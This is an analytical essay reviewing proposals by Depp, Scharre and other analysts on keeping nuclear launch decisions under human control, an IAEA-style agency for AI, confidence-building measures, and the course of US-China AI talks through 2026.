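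Depp and Scharre want the Pentagon to make it official policy to have people on board aircraft and submarines on nuclear missions, and then to press other countries to do the same. The US military has lost control of drones before. In 2011 a secret RQ-170 stealth drone ended up in Iranian hands after its operators lost contact. In 2017 a small Army drone lost its link in southern Arizona and flew more than 600 miles to Denver. America's new B-21 bomber will be able to fly some missions without a crew. In 2016 Robin Rand, the general in charge of Air Force bombers, wanted people on board for nuclear missions, but that was never official policy.

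Depp and Scharre worry mainly about Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater vehicle that Russia is developing, reportedly to strike back at the United States after a nuclear attack. They say Russia could in principle send it on patrol. Horowitz calls it more a torpedo than a platform, and reports a dispute over whether it exists and how close it is to deployment. If Poseidon only makes one-way trips, the ban that Depp and Scharre propose would not cover it.

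Horowitz also makes an argument for such vehicles. For a country with few nuclear weapons, drones that stay at sea or in the air for months might survive a first strike better than crewed vehicles that keep returning to base. Depp and Scharre think that resilient retaliatory forces make the world safer, so they need to show that the risk of accidents outweighs this benefit. It surely does for the United States, which has a large submarine fleet. This is less obvious for Pakistan or North Korea, whose governments have little reason to copy an American pledge that requires the United States to give up almost nothing.

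### A pledge by the nuclear powers

Like the Pentagon, France, the United Kingdom and the United States (2022) promised in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* to keep human control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. In March 2024, after the same idea was removed from the Political Declaration, Depp looked for somewhere else it could be adopted.

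Depp wanted to begin with the P5, which already meet regularly on nuclear issues. He expected resistance, especially from Russia. If Russia and China refused, the three Western powers could pressure them by winning support for their statement from other members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). India, Pakistan and Israel could also sign the statement or, if that was politically awkward, issue their own policies. He left out North Korea, perhaps the nuclear state least likely to agree. The NPT plan would also mean seeking support from many of the governments that had just objected to the clause, although many states without nuclear weapons accepted it at the Seoul summit that September.

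The breakthrough with China came on November 16, 2024, when Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). The Chinese version, which Lin quotes, specifies human control "instead of AI". China had declined to endorse the broader Seoul text two months earlier. It may have preferred the narrower wording or dealing directly with Washington.

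Other governments have since made statements too. The Arms Control Association has collected them, and they differ in whether they cover the information and advice that reach a leader:

| Country | Commitment | Covers information and advice? |
|---|---|---|
| United States, France, United Kingdom | Human control of actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions (2022) | Yes |
| China | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons (2024) | Not mentioned |
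| Pakistan | Endorsed the Seoul text, which repeats the 2022 wording (2024) | Yes |
| India | Decisions on nuclear weapons stay under human control (2026) | Not mentioned |
| Russia | Human judgment plays "a decisive role" in nuclear weapons (2026) | Unclear |

The association lists no statement by Israel or North Korea, but most of the other countries on Depp's list have now said roughly what he hoped, which is more than seemed likely in early 2024. However, they made their statements separately and in different words, and the association knows of no active talks between the major nuclear powers on putting the principle into practice.

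In their June 2026 follow-up, Scharre and Depp call all this "modest progress" and the Chinese statement "a valuable first step", one they had argued for. They don't claim to have caused it. Their first article mentioned rumors of such an agreement, so people were already discussing the idea before they wrote.

### Is the launch decision the main danger?

Scharre and Depp also report that nuclear AI is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. Some work continues, such as protecting nuclear command networks from cyberattack, but the department is mostly adopting AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work.

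Shanahan thinks the less understood danger lies in ordinary AI systems. A president in a crisis would rely on intelligence from all over the military and might not be told that AI had produced some of it. One model's error could pass into the next and grow. In 2025, Shanahan considered language models too unreliable for intelligence analysis that feeds nuclear decisions, and he worries even more about agents that act without supervision. He wants staff to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. Depp and Scharre had already assumed in 2024 that AI would support the intelligence behind nuclear decisions. But their questions are about systems that the Pentagon knows are part of nuclear operations, while Shanahan argues that it may not know which systems are.

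Singer (2026) argues in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* that the subject gets too much attention. He thinks political leaders would never hand the most important decision of their lives to AI, so it was easy for Biden and Xi to promise not to. He cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. Singer sees greater danger in arms races, leaders misjudging each other, and fast new weapons that leave leaders less time to decide. He would regulate hypersonic weapons first.

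Singer is probably right that no president will let a chatbot launch missiles, but "never" is too strong, given that the Soviet Union reportedly built Perimeter and two American analysts proposed a more automated system. He also reasonably says that leaders wouldn't blindly follow an AI's advice against their own judgment. But their judgment depends on what they have been told, and a president who would dismiss a chatbot's advice may well believe a general whose briefing came from one. Singer's priority is also open to dispute, since O'Brien argues that hypersonic glide weapons are slower than ordinary long-range missiles over long distances and so give leaders more warning.

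Horowitz raises a harder problem for Depp and Scharre's hope that the United States can set an example. He expects that governments confident they could retaliate after a nuclear attack will be careful with AI, while those that fear losing their weapons or leaders will be tempted to automate. If so, the countries that most need to make a pledge are the least likely to make or keep it, and American policy papers will do little to change that. Making those countries feel safer might, but that is much harder than drafting a norm.

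Cheating on an agreement would also be hard to detect. Satellites can photograph missile silos but not software, and Lin thinks even on-site inspectors couldn't tell what a computer was for if its owners wanted to hide it. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) still wants a binding agreement, with regular reports from military officials and independent audits. Lin would put more trust in each country limiting its own use of AI. If Lin is right, the most valuable part of the 2024 article is its list of questions, because the Pentagon can answer them without waiting for Russia or China.

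## What can agreements with China and other states achieve?

Addressing some risks from AI requires the cooperation of rivals. Depp's first articles on how to secure that cooperation, from June 2023, were mostly pessimistic. By spring 2024 he had proposed an agenda for talks between the United States and China. The two governments have since held such talks, though not quite in the way he recommended.

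### An atomic agency for AI

In 2023 the heads of OpenAI hoped for a global AI body based on governments' controls on nuclear weapons. The usual model was the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites and helps countries use nuclear technology peacefully. British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak took the idea to President Biden and wanted Britain to host the new body.

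Depp and his CNAS colleague Bill Drexel responded in *Every Country Is on Its Own on AI* (Foreign Policy, 2023) that such a body could in concept be very welcome. But they thought that setting one up quickly enough to match AI's progress was "likely a pipe dream", given the history of nuclear arms control and its state at the time. Two weeks later, Afina and Lewis (2023) complained in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* that the comparison with nuclear weapons was distorting the debate about regulation.

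In *Going Nuclear?*, Backovsky and Bryson make probably the best case for learning from the IAEA, and they name Drexel and Depp among the critics of that approach. They concede most of the critics' points about the history. The UN's first attempt at nuclear control, in 1946, ended in a Soviet veto, and the IAEA was founded more than a decade after Hiroshima. But they think the agency's structure matters more than its slow start. It has its own laboratories, a secretariat partly insulated from politics, and the expertise to inspect both public and private sites. In 2003 it was independent enough for its director to tell the Security Council, against the American position, that inspectors had found no weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. Backovsky and Bryson also argue that AI is tangible enough to inspect, since it runs on physical chips in buildings that need power and protection.

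This is a good argument about how to design an agency, but it does little to solve the timing problem. Backovsky and Bryson agree that the world can't wait 12 years, and their main suggestion for going faster is American leadership. Events have favored Drexel and Depp on timing. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) mentions a Chinese proposal for a world AI organization and talk at a G7 meeting of a US-led coalition. Neither was close to being an IAEA for AI in July 2026, three years after the *Foreign Policy* article.

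An agency would also have to offer countries some benefit for joining. In CyberScoop's *Does the world need an arms control treaty for AI?* (July 2023), the nuclear policy expert Carl Robichaud says states mostly join the IAEA for its help with things like radiotherapy and power plants. Scharre suggests a similar bargain for AI in the same article. Governments would control where advanced chips go, license large data centers and monitor who trains very capable models. Countries that joined would get easier access to those models for peaceful purposes, such as scientific research.

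Scharre's plan relied on labs keeping their best models behind online services. China's labs now release almost all of theirs openly, so a government can download a fairly good model without joining anything. The agency could still offer access to the best closed models, but their advantage over the best open ones may not be enough to make a country accept inspectors. Controlling the chips is difficult too. In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Horowitz and Kahn cite reports of large-scale smuggling of advanced Nvidia chips to China despite tight controls. They think the nuclear model inflates expectations and distracts from more practical rules.

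The political scientist Robert Trager told CyberScoop that major powers have never agreed to limit developing a technology that they considered very important to their security and had no military substitute for. FIIA, a Finnish foreign policy institute, is more hopeful, because the Cold War superpowers did agree to reduce their weapons for pragmatic reasons. But they already had far more warheads than they needed, and it is easier to give up some of a large stockpile than to stop developing something that might put you ahead. The treaties haven't lasted well either. FIIA notes that the United States left one on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, and that Russia suspended its participation in another, New START, in 2023.

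In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, McBride and Thierer (2025) quote the title of the Foreign Policy article, "every country on its own on AI", without naming Drexel or Depp. They use the phrase to describe a Cold War-like competition for technological superiority and conclude that the United States shouldn't accept binding limits on its AI, an argument the article's opening doesn't make. Illiberal countries would never keep to such limits, they argue, and checking would require access to models, data and code that nobody would grant. Drexel and Depp doubted that governments could build a global institution in time but thought it might do a lot of good, while McBride and Thierer mostly don't want one. They do think that dialogue between countries is wise, which leaves room for the kind of agreement Depp turned to next.

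### Smaller steps

In August 2023 Drexel and Depp were both among the authors of the workshop paper on confidence-building measures. OpenAI's geopolitics team and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab at the University of California had hosted the workshop. Such measures are usually voluntary, need only a few parties, and are easy to change or drop. Shoker and colleagues also point out that research on making a model safe is largely separate from research on making it more capable, so rivals can share safety tests without giving away what makes their models powerful. The workshop's main proposals were:

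| Measure | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis hotline | Officials call to find out who or what caused an incident | The other side may not answer |
| Incident sharing | Labs or governments report failures and near misses, perhaps to a common database | Nobody has settled what counts as an incident |
| System cards | Developers publish a model's intended uses, limits and test results | Outsiders struggle to check them, and a rival may exaggerate or understate |
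| Provenance records and watermarks | Developers attach a record of origin to AI-made content, or hide a signal in it, so that states can spot fakes | Forgers can remove watermarks or add them to genuine content |
| Joint red teaming | Experts from several countries probe a model for dangerous abilities | It takes a good deal of trust |
| Tabletop exercises | Officials act out a crisis and learn each other's emergency procedures | Even a simulation is hard to organize between hostile states |
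| Sharing datasets and evaluations | Labs exchange tests, and examples of requests that models should refuse | Export laws cover some of the information, and refusals only deal with known dangers |

Governments could also tell each other how they test and approve military AI. Just naming the officials who must approve a worrying system would reveal very little but might still reassure a rival.

One of the paper's cases shows why a hotline might matter more once AI is involved. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, after its Aegis combat system misidentified the plane as military. The commander of a nearby American ship had correctly concluded it was civilian, but he trusted the Aegis more than his own judgment and didn't pass on his assessment. If something like this happened between American and Chinese ships today, Beijing would urgently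 want to know whether an officer had chosen to attack or a machine had made a mistake.

But China might not answer a hotline. In February 2023, after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States, the Chinese military refused a call from Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin. Some researchers thought it saw hotlines as a way of making risky American behavior seem normal. Another thought Chinese officers mostly want to avoid blame or having to give their leaders bad news. If so, a new AI hotline will have the same problem, and exercises in calmer times could help more than better equipment.

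The paper doesn't show which of these measures Depp favored, since authors could contribute by writing, commenting on a draft or just sharing ideas at the workshop. The passage closest to Depp's other work calls an "IAEA for AI" a "potentially problematic" analogy. That passage reports the view of two discussion groups, and the paper doesn't name their members.

### A working group with China

In November 2023 Biden and Xi met in San Francisco and committed their governments to a working group on AI. By April 2024 the governments had made little progress in deciding what it would do, and Depp offered suggestions in *A Blueprint for a Functional China-US Working Group on AI*, published in The Diplomat. He thought the hardest task would be establishing "regular, repeated, and reliable contact".

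His advice on keeping the group going was to limit complaints. China would want to talk about American export controls, and the United States about China's use of AI to violate human rights. The two sides couldn't avoid these subjects entirely, but a working group wasn't going to settle them, so it should move on quickly to four practical matters:

1. They could share standards and procedures for testing AI. Both countries had signed the Bletchley Declaration at Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023, and Depp thought it gave them something to build on.
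2. They could share information about safety incidents, in a form that the other side would believe and act on.
3. They could agree on what happens when a drone loses contact while both navies are in the area. The navies often meet in the Western Pacific and will probably bring more and more autonomous vessels and aircraft with them.
4. They could tell each other how they keep nuclear launch decisions under human control in practice. Depp called this "more fraught" but possible.

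The drone proposal is the most original. A captain who sees a silent drone approaching can't tell whether it has broken down, is spying or is about to attack. A procedure might require a drone without a signal to stop or turn for home, and specify which navy may recover it, though Depp doesn't go into this detail. Shoker and colleagues note that in 2021 Horowitz and Scharre had already suggested an agreement on incidents involving autonomous military systems.

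The plan has an internal conflict. Depp wanted to keep security out of the discussion of testing, which mostly concerns civilian products, so that the two sides could speak more candidly. But he also put naval drones and nuclear launches on the same group's agenda. Chinese officials who expect to discuss nuclear command in that group will probably be guarded about civilian testing too. A separate group for the military items, or an agreement to postpone them until the civilian exchanges were going well, might have solved this, but Depp proposed neither.

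Civilian AI has also become harder to separate from security. In 2024, Depp wrote that military AI systems were rare. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, points out that commercial models such as Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 have found software vulnerabilities that experts had missed for decades. Testing how well a model does this also shows how useful it would be for cyberattacks. Singer would therefore let the United States and China discuss how to organize a red team, but not how they try to make a model disclose sensitive data or what specialist knowledge developers feed into models on subjects like biology.

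### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The American and Chinese governments held their first AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, a month after Depp's article. MacCarthy and Schonander say the meeting was about military uses of AI, while Singer describes an American attempt to discuss the most extreme risks. All three say the talks went wrong when the United States sent technical experts, China sent foreign policy and political officials, and the discussion drifted to trade and politics. Singer says the Chinese side mainly wanted export controls removed.

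Depp correctly predicted what China would complain about, but his remedy was too weak. He told the two sides to move on quickly from their grievances, which works only if both have brought people who can discuss something else. He mentioned technical skills only in passing, as something the delegations would need if they wrote standards themselves. Regular contact didn't follow either. By July 2026 the two governments were planning the first AI dialogue of Trump's second term, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

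Biden and Xi made their statement on human control of nuclear weapons in November 2024. Depp had expected this subject to be harder than sharing test standards, but the leaders addressed it first. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that the two sides only had to negotiate when and how to announce the policy, not the policy itself. Depp had also wanted each country to explain how it puts the principle into practice.

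MacCarthy and Schonander trace the new talks to April 7, 2026, when Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities and that the company wouldn't release the model publicly. Trump and Xi agreed to a dialogue in Beijing in May. The two countries' trade negotiators were put in charge of it, and Fudan University predicted that it would lean toward trade issues such as export controls. The first session took place in September as part of a round of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

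This arrangement only partly suits Depp's plan. He wanted regular contact most, and Fudan University calls the trade teams a relatively frequent and stable channel. But the trade teams are also the most likely to talk about export controls, and he wanted to keep that discussion short.

Trump and Xi met again in Washington later that month. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) confirms that they agreed to hold another round of the dialogue in November and to set up a channel for AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. The AI incident channel resembles both the hotline and the incident sharing from the 2023 workshop, and it has the same main problem. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found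 it unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that in mid-November public statements still didn't specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 10 that he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. Depp made a very similar proposal in 2024.

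Trump and Xi's third meeting of the year, in Shenzhen on November 19, may have produced something broader. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. But AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him first saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and later that no "major military operation" should start without a human. Under the second, narrower version, a drone could still choose its own targets once a person had approved the operation. Xi spoke more generally, calling for the two countries to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

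Export controls remain in place. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes big unresolved disputes over AI chips, and the United States had tightened its rules again that same week. It is unclear whether the dialogue round due in November took place. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. At the start of December 2026, the governments had taken up Depp's proposals on testing and incidents but had shown little public progress on them, and none of these meetings seems to have produced an agreement on stray drones.

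### Should the two sides negotiate?

MacCarthy and Schonander agree with Depp about much of this. They want senior officials and technical experts to meet regularly about testing, with export controls kept separate. But they don't think the talks should be a negotiation, and say the aim shouldn't be a treaty "or even shared norms". Each side would describe how it finds and reduces certain risks, such as cyberattacks, help with making weapons, and failures that could damage critical infrastructure. Each would then do what it thought best. Agreements on red lines might come later, once there was more trust.

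For testing, this is probably better than Depp's version. An American lab that learns a good way to find dangerous abilities in a model benefits from using it whether or not Chinese labs do the same, so there is no need to bargain. This doesn't work for drones, because separate policies don't help, however sensible, if one navy treats a silent drone as a breakdown and the other treats it as an attack. The navies have to agree on the same rule, as drivers have to agree on a side of the road. This is a modest agreement, because neither navy has to give up a weapon and each would notice fairly soon if the other ignored it. Depp was right to include it, although navies are better placed to work it out than trade officials.

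Others want the talks to achieve more. MacCarthy and Schonander quote Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, who hopes for agreements that place some constraints on AI development in China and modest ones on American capabilities. The analyst Paul Triolo thinks the two governments could define red lines on subjects including cyber operations and autonomous military escalation. Neither outcome seems likely soon. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, The Straits Times reports.

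There is also some doubt about each side's reasons for joining talks. Former American officials told Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, that safety talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. This argument may help persuade skeptics in Congress, but Chinese officials also read the *South China Morning Post*, where it appeared. They are unlikely to be candid about a failed safety test if they believe the Americans have come to look for weaknesses.

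Even so, regular meetings might be worthwhile before there is much to agree on. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need to talk regularly, which was Depp's main point in 2024. Officials who already know each other are more likely to answer a call like Austin's.

### The Pentagon's invitation

Depp was less hopeful about China in June 2023. Kathleen Hicks, the deputy secretary of defense, had written an op-ed about the Pentagon's approach to AI that challenged China to join American efforts to use it responsibly. In comments published by CNAS, Depp called this a "charm offensive" and doubted that the challenge would "yield much". He thought Hicks was really writing for America's partners, who would be reassured that the United States was open to including China.

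This has held up fairly well as a prediction about the invitation itself. China stayed out of the Political Declaration and declined to endorse the closing documents of the military AI summits in 2024 and 2026, but it signed the Bletchley Declaration within five months of Depp's comment. Drexel, commenting alongside Depp, saw no sign that China wanted to cooperate further and noted that it had yet to promise that humans would stay in charge of its nuclear weapons, a promise it made seventeen months later.

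There isn't much evidence that American appeals caused the change. Singer thinks China has come to take extreme risks more seriously, and points to the Shanghai AI Lab, which now runs its own tests for them. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the lab's results were similar to Anthropic's. Josh Wallin, the third CNAS commentator in 2023, had recommended that American and Chinese engineers share technical information about testing. In 2026, the two governments say they intend to do roughly this.
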